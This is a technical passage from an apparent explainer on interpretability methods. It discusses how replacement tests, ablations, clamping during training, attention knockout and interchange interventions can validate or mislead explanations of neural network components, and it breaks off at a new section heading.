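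Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that mattered to the model. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", copied in neuron activations from the same prompt with 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. They selected neurons with high-scoring descriptions of the relevant concept, such as numbers or places. On most tasks, copying these neurons' activations changed the answer about as often as copying those of random neurons. Neurons selected by how well their activity tracked the relevant words changed the answer much more often, so useful neurons existed, but selecting by description mostly missed them. Copying a single neuron's activation was not enough to change the answer on any task.

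Two later projects again used substitution. One of them, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), adapts the ablation score to image classifiers. It multiplies the simulated activation by one fitted constant, shifts it by another, and substitutes the result for the neuron's real activation. The score compares the resulting damage with the damage from fixing the neuron at its mean. An image model supplies the simulated activations much more cheaply than GPT-4 can, so each test can use 10,000 images.

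*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* is the closest counterpart to the work on attention heads, because it replaces many units at once. The experimenters first trained a transcoder to imitate one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder had 32,768 units, of which 32 were active on any token. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, then used a description of each unit to predict how active the unit should be, on a scale from zero to ten. Testing 10,000 prompts this way took 327 million predictions.

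Simulating all the units raised Pythia's loss to its level after 10 to 15% of training, about the same as setting the block's output to zero. The transcoder alone raised the loss to its level after about 25% of training, so the descriptions caused only part of the increase. But replacing only the units with the best descriptions didn't do much better than zeroing them, and replacing randomly chosen units did worse.

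The main cause was false alarms. On average, the descriptions correctly ruled out about 80% of the cases in which a unit was inactive. With 32,768 units, that means about 6,500 false alarms on every token, compared with 32 units that should be active. Even at 99%, there would be more than 300. The experimenters therefore rescaled the predictions so that each unit was predicted to be active about as often as it really was. This removed most of the false alarms but also many correct predictions. With a better estimate of how often each unit was active, the simulated version did beat zeroing, so some of the shortfall came from calibration.

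For a neuron that is usually inactive, or a head that usually attends to the first token, predicting the default is right in most cases, so an explanation is useful only if it also predicts the exceptions. The programs did better than the descriptions by this standard, since in two models they gave lower perplexity than deletion did, starting with the first replacements.

Huang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a programming language might be better than English for writing descriptions, partly because phrases like "related to", which appeared in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions, leave it unclear what a description covers. The success of the attention programs fits this suggestion, but their task was also easier. A program only redistributes a fixed amount of attention among vectors that the trained head still computes, while a simulated unit that is wrongly active adds its full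 output to the residual stream.

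## What does a replacement show if the network is trained around it?

The replacement tests described so far overwrite part of a finished network and leave its other weights unchanged. Researchers can also insert the replacement before training ends and let the other weights adapt to it. This tests whether a network could learn to work with the replacement, whereas overwriting part of a finished network tests a claim about what that network does.

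For example, suppose a head outputs 3.5, and a researcher's rule gets the sign wrong and returns −3.5. If the rule replaces the head in a finished network, the later layers receive the opposite of what they learned to use, and the predictions will probably get worse. If training continues after the replacement, those layers can learn to flip the sign, and the network may end up as good as before. Only the test without further training would reveal that the rule is wrong about the original head.

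### A network that learns induction suddenly

Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, appear suddenly during training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained networks around replacements to find out why. Their transformer has two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. Each training example shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of them. The network has to give the repeated character's label, so for "A 0 B 1 A" the answer is 0. The labels change at random between examples, so the network can't memorise which label belongs to which character.

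The network first learns to choose between the two labels in the example, so it is right half the time. The loss stays at about 0.69 for a while, then falls suddenly, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. The second-layer heads start attending to the right label during the same period.

### Redundant heads

In the finished network, removing any one second-layer head hardly changes the accuracy. Removing even the strongest, Head 3, lowers it by only about 1%. But when Singh and colleagues removed the other seven heads, Head 3 reached 98% accuracy by itself. Because the remaining heads make up for a missing one, an effect called self-repair, removing heads one at a time badly understates what each can do.

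The first layer has similar redundancy. Three of its heads attend to the previous token, and any one of them is enough for Head 3 to reach above-chance accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also trained eight new networks from the same starting weights, each with only one second-layer head active throughout training. All eight became nearly perfect at the task, only somewhat later than the full network. Head 2 can therefore learn the whole task when trained alone, but in the finished eight-head network it gets only 75% when it works alone. The success of the network trained with only Head 2 thus doesn't show that Head 2 is enough for the task in the original network.

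### Clamping the five steps

To study how the circuit forms, Singh and colleagues divided the usual two-head account of induction more finely, into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information forward.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to a key.
5. It copies the label to the output.

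They then held some of these steps at their ideal values from the start of training while the network learned the others. They call this clamping. To clamp the matching in "A 0 B 1 A", for instance, they put all of the last position's attention on "0". To clamp the copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's scores for those answers.

These clamps fix activations because fixing weights didn't work well. Where information sits in the residual stream depends on a network's random starting weights. When the researchers gave a new network the first layer of a trained one, the new network's second layer learned much faster if both networks had the same starting weights.

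A simple model explains how to read the resulting loss curves. Suppose training adjusts three numbers, a, b and c, until their product is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The push on a at each step is then proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers are 0.1, the push on a is about 0.01, so a hardly moves. The same is true of b and c, so the loss stays flat until all three have grown, then drops quickly. If we hold b and c at 1 and a starts at 0.1, the push on a is 0.9 and the loss falls smoothly from the start. (Singh and colleagues use vectors rather than single numbers.) A plateau followed by a sudden drop therefore suggests that several parts depend on each other to learn, while a smooth curve suggests that only one part still has to be learned.

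The clamping experiments used networks with only Head 3 active in the second layer:

| Clamped steps | Still to learn | Loss curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 examples |
| 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 examples |
| 1, 2, 4, and the query and key in 3 | Copying | Smooth |
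| 5, and the value in 3 | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 examples |
| 1, 2, 5, and the value in 3 | Matching | Nearly smooth |

Supplying the previous-token attention pattern barely helps, so learning that pattern can't be the main difficulty. Supplying the whole first-layer computation makes the drop much sharper, but the plateau remains, so at least two parts must still be interacting. When only copying is left to learn, the curve is smooth. When the network has to learn both the first layer and matching, there is still a plateau, which nearly disappears if the researchers supply the first layer too.

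Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop comes from three interacting subcircuits: the first layer (steps 1 and 2), matching (step 4 with the query and key in step 3) and copying (step 5 with the value in step 3). The role of copying was surprising because most earlier work had treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching.

This conclusion depends on judging the shapes of curves. The clamp on steps 1 and 2 also makes the task easier, because it supplies information about the previous token separately from the current token's vector. In the real network, that information is added to the vector, and the second layer has to separate the two.

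However, the researchers also checked the division by varying the number of characters and labels. With more characters, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't, while adding labels made only copying take much longer. Both changes delayed the sudden drop in the full network. More characters would plausibly require more precise matching, and more labels more precise copying, so this is good evidence that the two are separate parts of what this network has to learn. The main results also held for five sets of starting weights. It is much less certain whether the same three parts explain the sudden appearance of induction heads in large language models.

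### A clamped network can learn a different mechanism

Singh and colleagues compared clamping with a test on copies of an ordinary network saved at different points in training. They gave each copy a perfect matching pattern, without any further training, and measured the loss. Copying seems to appear suddenly in this test, but it improves smoothly in the clamped network.

Both results can be right. The saved copies show how well the ordinary network could copy at each point, while the clamped network shows how fast copying develops if matching is perfect from the start, which never happens in ordinary training. Singh and colleagues prefer clamping because it intervenes in the learning itself, so it can show which parts slow the development of others. The saved copies are better evidence for claims about what the ordinary network was doing at a particular point.

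In another experiment, a head was clamped so that it attended only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task, with a smooth loss curve, by copying both labels from the example and then subtracting the wrong one. The replacement therefore passed even though it reversed the head's behaviour, because the network learned a different mechanism that could use it. If the same attention pattern were imposed only after normal training, it would presumably push the output towards the wrong answer.

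When the clamped head divided its attention equally between the two labels, the network learned to use the other heads instead. Good performance after training around a replacement may therefore mean that the replacement is right, that the network has learned to use it for something else, or that the network no longer uses it.

### Fixed patterns in translation models and encoders

Researchers in machine translation had already trained networks around fixed attention patterns, mainly to simplify the networks. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020), Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann fixed seven of the eight attention heads in each layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The patterns depended only on position, such as attending to the previous or next token. For English to German, the BLEU score, which measures overlap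 with a reference translation, fell only from 25.02 to 24.63.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaced all self-attention, in which a text attends to itself, with bell curves centred on or next to the current token. On English-to-Romanian translation, this network scored 32.9, compared with 33.0 for one with learned attention. A network trained without any self-attention scored 27.0.

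The bell curves recover 98% of what self-attention adds to the score, by the formula for effect explained. That would be an excellent result in a replacement test on a finished network, but You and colleagues trained each network separately, so it doesn't show whether the learned heads had been computing anything like a bell curve. It shows that a translation network can do without learned self-attention if it is trained without it from the start. This finding doesn't extend to the attention from the translation back to the source sentence. When they fixed that by position too, the score fell to 25.5.

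Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, ran an experiment that falls between the two kinds. They took trained encoders such as BERT, froze their weights, and replaced every attention pattern with its average over many texts. They then trained a new classifier on top for each task, so the classifier could adapt to the replacement but the encoder couldn't. Performance fell by an average of 8% compared with classifiers trained the same way on encoders with their original attention. The drop was larger when they tested the encoders on filling in missing words, the task most of them were originally trained for.

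They also compared different fixed patterns. On recognising names in text, the frozen encoder RoBERTa scored 0.92 with its own attention, 0.89 with averages measured from its heads, 0.77 with a simple rule that favours nearby tokens, and 0.57 with the heads' contributions removed. Similar position-based rules did almost as well as learned attention in the translation experiments, where the whole network had trained with them. The tasks and models differ, but this contrast is what one would expect if much of the success in translation came from adaptation.

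### Freezing heads halfway through training

The most detailed evidence about adaptation comes from *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, which aimed to make training more efficient. Halfway through training a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, the researchers chose the heads whose attention patterns varied least from text to text, froze each at its average pattern, and continued training. Freezing 25% of the heads raised the final perplexity by 0.77% on average over three runs, and freezing half raised it by 2.49%. In a model with about a billion parameters, freezing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.51%.

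Most of this success depends on the training that follows. In one run, freezing 36 heads at the midpoint immediately raised perplexity by about 5.1%, but the difference had shrunk to 0.67% by the end of training. Freezing 25% of the heads after training raised perplexity by 8.2%.

The same replacements can rank in opposite orders when tested before and after further training. Choosing heads instead by how little the replacement changed the residual stream gave a set of 36 heads with less degradation before further training (4.1%) but more after it (0.79%).

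The researchers also compared five kinds of fixed pattern in the same heads. The table gives the final rise in perplexity in a single run, which is why the average pattern costs slightly less here than the 0.77% above:

| Fixed pattern | 10% of heads | 25% of heads | 50% of heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the head's attention patterns | 0.177% | 0.662% | 2.649% |
| Average of its scores, followed by softmax | 0.174% | 0.665% | 2.780% |
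| Random rows drawn around its average pattern | 0.186% | 0.687% | 2.825% |
| Random preferences for positions and distances | 0.225% | 0.773% | 3.214% |
| Random scores with the head's own means and variances | 0.226% | 0.775% | 3.254% |

The random preferences for positions and distances contain no information about what the head did before. Yet when 25% of heads are replaced, the network does only 0.11 percentage points worse with them than with each head's own average pattern. The average pattern does better at all three replacement rates, so it carries some useful information, but most of the network's good performance must come from something else.

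The kind of head this method selects is probably part of the explanation. The selected heads spread their attention widely, with 19% on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. They put almost none on the first token, so they aren't attention sinks. A head that averages the values of thousands of tokens may give a similar output under many different weightings.

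Three further runs tested the choice of heads and compared freezing with deletion. Freezing the steadiest 25% of heads worsened performance by 0.66%. Freezing randomly chosen heads at their averages, with the same number taken from each layer, worsened it by 1.28%, nearly twice as much. Deleting the steady heads and continuing training worsened it by 0.81%. With deletion as the baseline, the average patterns have an effect explained of only about 18%. A small drop in performance from freezing therefore mostly reflects the choice of heads and how well the network adapted.

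Deleting heads can even raise perplexity less than freezing them. In a later comparison, the researchers completed the model's ordinary training, altered 25% of its heads and then trained it further. Freezing the steadiest heads raised perplexity by about 1.6%, while deleting the heads to which the loss was least sensitive raised it by about 1.3%.

The frozen model did better than the ordinary one after the researchers trained both further on a memory task, in which a model sees pairs of symbols and has to recall each symbol's partner. They trained on eight pairs and tested on 64. The frozen model recalled 54% correctly and the ordinary model 26%, although the frozen model's score varied a lot between runs. Freezing heads in an ordinary model that had already learned the task didn't give the same consistent advantage. The frozen patterns seem to have become useful during the later training,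 so their usefulness isn't evidence of what the original heads did.

### Claims about learning and claims about mechanism

Training around a replacement can support some causal claims that a test on a finished network can't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about induction heads. Removing one from a finished network shows that the network needs it, but not that the ability it supports developed because the induction circuit formed. Olsson and colleagues tested the second claim in 2022 by building the previous-token step into the attention computation, so that the circuit could form within a single layer.

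Such experiments are better evidence about the original mechanism if the ordinary network turns out to work the same way. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer's learning with 19 quantities. In ordinary training, the loss falls as three of them grow, which together make up an induction head. When the researchers trained the network with only these three, the loss followed almost the same curve, slightly earlier. The network therefore forms an induction head in ordinary training and can do so without the other 16 quantities.

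Without evidence from the ordinary network, researchers can easily mistake a possible mechanism for the real one. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on a version of the character task in which each character always has the same label. The network first used induction, then changed to finding the character's memorized label in the example and copying it. The second-layer heads stayed nearly the same during the change, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

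A network with only one layer can learn this later strategy too, but the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues trained still relied on its first layer. When they cut off that layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

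## Is passing a replacement test stronger evidence than an ablation?

Passing a replacement test can be much stronger evidence for a rule than an ablation, but only if most false rules would fail the same test. Ablating the component is one way to check this, so a pass reported without an ablation is weak evidence.

### What an ablation shows

Researchers often describe these tests in terms of necessity and sufficiency. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests necessity. A replacement test measures sufficiency in a narrower sense, because the rest of the network keeps running unchanged. A pass shows that the stated rule is good enough to replace that one component on the inputs tested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic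 Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that both terms hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tried. A head could be necessary for continuing a story but useless for continuing code.

Suppose that zeroing a head raises a model's loss from 3.00 to 3.20. The model evidently uses the head, but the result is consistent with "attend to the previous token", "attend to the nearest noun" and any other rule that would make the head useful. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart an equivalence class. In one of their examples, changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. This shows that interventions there affect refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains the refusal mechanism.

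Self-repair makes a small ablation effect harder to interpret. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which had therefore not been trained to work with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual heads across the full range of training text, although the repair was incomplete and noisy. The redundant induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied are an extreme case, since removing any one of them had hardly any effect.

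The word "repair" may be misleading. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the other components don't react to the loss. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. When they reversed the signal in these neurons step by step, 68 of the 81 later units they measured responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Suppose a head adds 10 to the right answer's score and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds. Deleting the head removes both the 10 it added and the 4 the neuron subtracted, so the score falls by only 6, even though no other component has changed how it works.

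This also means that zero, mean and resampling ablation remove different amounts of signal, depending on the data. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, +1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The researcher doesn't choose where on this scale each kind of ablation falls.

An ablation can miss an important component even when no other component compensates for its loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which patching any one of several components flips the decision, but deleting any one of them doesn't. The same thing happens in a simple case where two heads each add 2 to a score and a positive total means "yes". On another input, each head would subtract 3. Deleting one head leaves a total of 2, which is still "yes", but patching in its value from the other input gives 2 − 3 = −1,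 which is "no".

### How much should a pass change our minds?

A rule specifies a component's output on every input, so it can be wrong in many more ways than the claim that the component matters. For example, at "down" in "the cat sat down", the previous-token rule selects "sat" and the nearest-noun rule selects "cat". If later layers depend on information about "sat", only the previous-token rule should pass the replacement test, whereas an ablation can't distinguish between the two rules.

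The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often false rules also pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher tests 1,000 rules, 300 of which are true, and that true rules pass 90% of the time, so 270 of them pass. If false rules pass 80% of the time, 560 of the 700 false rules also pass, and the chance that a passing rule is true is 270/830, or about 0.33, barely higher than the 0.3 chance before the test. If false rules pass only 10% of the time, 70 pass, and the chance rises to 270/340, or about 0.79.

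| True rules that pass | False rules that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The same arithmetic applies to ablation. If the rule and its rivals all imply that the head is useful, then damage from removing the head is equally likely under each of them, and belief in the rule stays at 0.3. Ablation gives stronger evidence when the rule and its rivals differ on where the head matters. For example, if removing the head hurts predictions only in sentences with names, that favours a rule about names over one about the previous token.

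### Why false rules pass

Nobody knows the pass rate of false rules in advance, but an ablation gives a first indication. Ablating a component in effect tests the simplest possible replacement rule, that the component's output doesn't depend on the input. If that rule passes, many other false rules probably will too. For example, TinyLlama ran about as well without its removable heads as with programs in their place.

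Even when ablation does a lot of damage, a plausible rival hypothesis may also pass the replacement test. For example, the head might need to attend to some recent word, but which one might not matter much. The only way to find out is to write the rivals down and run them, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their scrambled helix. The rivals should be rules that a sensible person might have proposed, because beating absurd rules gives little evidence about a good alternative.

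A replacement test is also easier to pass when more of the component is left as trained, as with the copy suppression head. Self-repair can help a false rule pass too, by hiding the damage from its errors as it does with an ablation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that activation patching studies usually take for granted that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. Replacement tests rely on the same assumption, because a hand-specified component might produce the right answer through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

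Finally, replacements that pass separately may not pass together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared patching two places separately with patching them together in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the expected interaction was more than ten times as strong under joint patching as under separate patching. Two flawed rules could each pass alone because the other learned component is still in place and compensates for the error.

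### What does a failure show?

The obvious explanation for a failed test is that the rule is wrong. If so, performance should drop mostly on inputs where the rule and the real component disagree. For example, if a previous-token rule fails mostly at full stops, and the real head attends to other tokens there, the researcher has found a specific mistake in the rule.

A rule may also fail the test because it is right but imprecise. For example, a previous-token rule may put all of a head's attention on the previous token when the head itself puts only 0.8 there. If fitting one constant fixes the problem on new text, the idea behind the rule was probably right. But every constant added after a failure also makes it easier for a false rule to pass.

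A third possibility is that the handwritten rule produces values outside the head's usual range, and the network handles them badly. A researcher can check this by leaving the real head in place and adding random errors as large as the rule's. If these reduce performance as much as the rule did, the network is sensitive to errors of that size in general, and the failure is weaker evidence against the rule.

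A low score can therefore go with an explanation that is right about the main parts, like the simple account of induction heads.

### Is the test too strict?

One objection is that the explanation that matches a network exactly may not be the best one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". A network might do this correctly except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. A simple algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results wouldn't quite match this network, while one with an exception for that pair would match it perfectly. But the simple algorithm lets us say that the network made a mistake, and it may predict more about how the network behaves on new objects. A test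 that rewards only exact matching would still favour the algorithm with the exception.

Learned components also tend to do several things at once, some of which barely affect the task. A strict enough test would reject almost every rule short enough for a person to understand.

The opposing argument is that we can't tell in advance which details are unimportant. A head may have a behavior that makes no difference on children's stories but a large difference on legal contracts. If a researcher dismisses it as noise because the average loss on the stories hardly changed, the explanation will fail without warning on the contracts. A generous allowance for small errors also lets a researcher hide a rule's failures.

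In the last row of the table, the test is so strict that half of the true rules fail, and only 5% of false ones pass. A pass still raises belief in a rule from 0.3 to 0.81, but a failure lowers it only to 0.18, compared with 0.05 in the row above. This suggests that strict tests are fine as long as researchers don't treat a failure as a refutation. They are a bad way to discard ideas early in a project, when most rules are still rough.

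### Blocking only the attention that a rule names

Attention knockout falls between removing a whole head and replacing its attention pattern. It blocks only the attention that should matter if the hypothesis is right. The researcher sets the chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so those weights become zero and the remaining weights in the row scale up to sum to one.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used ablation to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They ran Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on repeated random tokens and ranked each model's heads by how strongly they showed the induction pattern, in which a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They then selected the top 1% of heads (about 10 in Llama and 23 in InternLM2)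 and the top 3%.

In one task, the prompt shows four-letter sequences. Sequences that repeat two letters, such as X H X H, are labeled "Foo", and random ones are labeled "Bar". The model has to label a new sequence. In another task, the prompt shows pairs of words, such as a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession, and each kind of pair has its own label. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both tasks. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, using mean ablation.

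| Change | Llama, letters | Llama, words | InternLM2, letters | InternLM2, words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.3 | 99.4 | 88.1 | 95.6 |
| Ablate top 1% | 59.7 | 96.2 | 73.4 | 90.0 |
| Block their induction pattern | 65.3 | 97.3 | 72.1 | 88.2 |
| Ablate random 1% | 85.9 | 99.3 | 86.9 | 94.6 |
| Ablate top 3% | 51.5 | 69.4 | 72.5 | 89.1 |
| Block their induction pattern | 58.7 | 82.2 | 61.2 | 83.3 |
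| Ablate random 3% | 79.7 | 98.3 | 84.1 | 96.3 |

On the letter task, blocking the pattern in Llama's top 1% of heads lowers performance by 26.0 points, which is 82% of the drop from ablating those heads. This is more informative than the ablation alone because it ties most of the drop to particular attention weights. On the word task with 3% of heads, the share is only 57%, so those heads probably also do something else useful.

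In InternLM2, blocking the heads' attention pattern does more harm than ablating the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern. A simpler explanation is that the softmax moves the blocked attention to other tokens, so the heads output misleading information, while an ablated head would output only its average. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens in the same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

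A rival hypothesis, that these heads attend to the labels, would also predict much the same drop as the induction hypothesis. The prompt ends in a colon, and the tokens that followed earlier colons are the labels, so blocking the induction pattern stops the heads from attending to any of the example labels from the position where the model answers.

Like ablation, knockout can show that something is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved. A complementary test would keep only the attention specified by the rule and remove the rest. McDougall and colleagues did something close to this with the copy suppression head.

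### Swapping values between inputs

Interchange interventions are also more specific than ablation, but they don't require the researcher to write down a component's activations. They are part of the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the algorithm's output as changing that part has on the network's output.

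Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in one place, and then adds the third. For the input (1, 3, 5), the stored sum should be 4 and the answer 9. For (4, 5, 6), the stored sum should be 9. If we replace the 4 in the first calculation with this 9, the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 3, 5), replaces the activation in the hypothesized place with the one from (4, 5, 6), and checks whether the network also answers 14.

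Swapping in an activation from another input can separate rival hypotheses that an ablation can't. For example, a researcher might take a network that adds three numbers and copy the activation of one part from a run where the first number is 4 and the total is 15 into a run where the last two numbers are 3 and 5. If that part stored only the first number, the network would answer 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If it stored the total, the network would answer 15. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the answer that the hypothesized algorithm predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher instead swaps values that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and expects no change.

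The main objection is to how researchers find where to swap. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers train a reversible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates, then convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can make any algorithm match any network that solves the task.

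Their experiments also included networks that couldn't solve the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a complicated enough map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. These models had learned nothing about language, so the map must have supplied the solution, which in the earlier calculation means that false hypotheses passed every time.

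The map did fail when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training data, which supports Geiger and colleagues' reply. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs, and contrived maps are unlikely to do so.

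Many researchers use only linear maps, which can compute far less than nonlinear ones. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear map can link two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that only distinguishes between inputs and one that changes the output. Using such a map, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the language model Pythia-1B preferred a singular or a plural verb, as if the correct forms were "the man is" and "the woman are".

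A less obvious case comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The hypothesis was that the model stores whether to carry a one. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and gives 91, so swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. A linear map with only slightly more freedom than the usual kind made such swaps work well. But the same carry information could also be made to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible account of addition predicts.

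An ablation then gave a further reason not to trust the replacement test, even though that test is more specific and the hypothesis had passed it. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They acknowledge that self-repair might explain part of this, but the small drop is strong evidence that Llama doesn't normally use those dimensions to carry.

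## How can a false explanation pass, and how does confirmation bias help it?

Some false explanations pass a replacement test because the test can't distinguish them from the true one. Others pass because researchers, usually without meaning to, choose a version of the test that favours the explanation.

### Different rules with the same outputs

A test that compares only outputs must give the same score to extensionally equivalent rules, which always produce the same output from the same input. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, which studies the method on small programs built by the experimenters, illustrates this with the sorting algorithms quicksort and mergesort. Suppose a researcher believes that part of a network runs quicksort and writes the hypothesis as "this part sorts the list". The hypothesis will also pass if the part runs mergesort, so a pass is no evidence for quicksort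 over mergesort. The experimenters found this easy to overlook when a task seemed to have one obvious solution.

More detailed hypotheses are easier to refute. In one experiment, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 hypotheses proposed a different order. Every order gives the same total, but causal scrubbing gave a higher loss to hypotheses that were wrong about the partial sums. For example, suppose the program starts by adding the first two digits, but the hypothesis is that it starts with the first and third. Under that hypothesis, the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 9, 0, 5 both have a partial sum of 4, so the second can be swapped in for the first. The program's actual partial sums are 3 and 13, so the swap changes the total. A replacement test becomes stricter in the same way if the researcher also replaces the intermediate results that the rule predicts.

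In a real network, a rule can be wrong about a head's attention pattern but right about its output. The self-attention rule for copy-seeking heads, which scored 97%, is one example. Rival explanations can then persist for years, as in the dispute over networks trained on group multiplication.

Rules that agree on the test set may also disagree on every other input. The experimenters warn that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

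### Errors that cancel out

A test that scores a rule by its average error can even accept one whose outputs differ from the network's. The first example in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses the XOR task, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network does the task badly because it always returns the first bit, while the hypothesis is that it returns the second.

| Input | Correct answer | Network | Network's error | Rule | Rule's error |
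| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

The rule corrects the network's mistake on 01 and makes a new one on 10, so the average doesn't change. Causal scrubbing misses the problem too. It keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which makes the network wrong half the time on every input. The measured loss was 0.51, and the difference from 0.5 is probably sampling noise.

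One could dismiss this example because the network does no better than chance. Shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.5, so the loss-recovered formula would divide zero by zero.

The second example avoids that objection. The input is three digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is their sum. The network returns the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis says that the last number doesn't matter, which allows causal scrubbing to replace it at random. With the digits 3, 5 and 1, four cases are equally likely:

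| Last number | Replaced by | Correct answer | Network's output | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffling the labels raises it to 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss, even though the network uses the last number every time. But if we square the errors, the average rises from 4 to 6, so the test detects the mistake.

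The experimenters recommend looking at the loss on individual examples, which they say Redwood Research had started to do. Both mistakes are easy to see there. In the sum task, for example, half of the swaps change the error by 2. This works well against cancellation, but it can miss other differences. If a substitute returned the sum minus 2, its error would be 2 on every example, like the network's, but its output would be 4 lower. Only comparing the outputs directly would show the difference.

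Cancellation is more likely when the network makes many errors, because a false rule then has more opportunities to improve on the network. Language models always have a substantial loss, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Some formulas lowered the loss of even the nearly perfect modular addition network.

Averages can also hide that a network does a task in more than one way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing methods for finding circuits (the sets of components that carry out a task) to data that mixed two tasks. The model handled these tasks through different mechanisms, but the methods returned a single circuit, which can still score well. The proposed remedy is to group the examples by how the model processes them before looking for a circuit.

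### Test data without the hard cases

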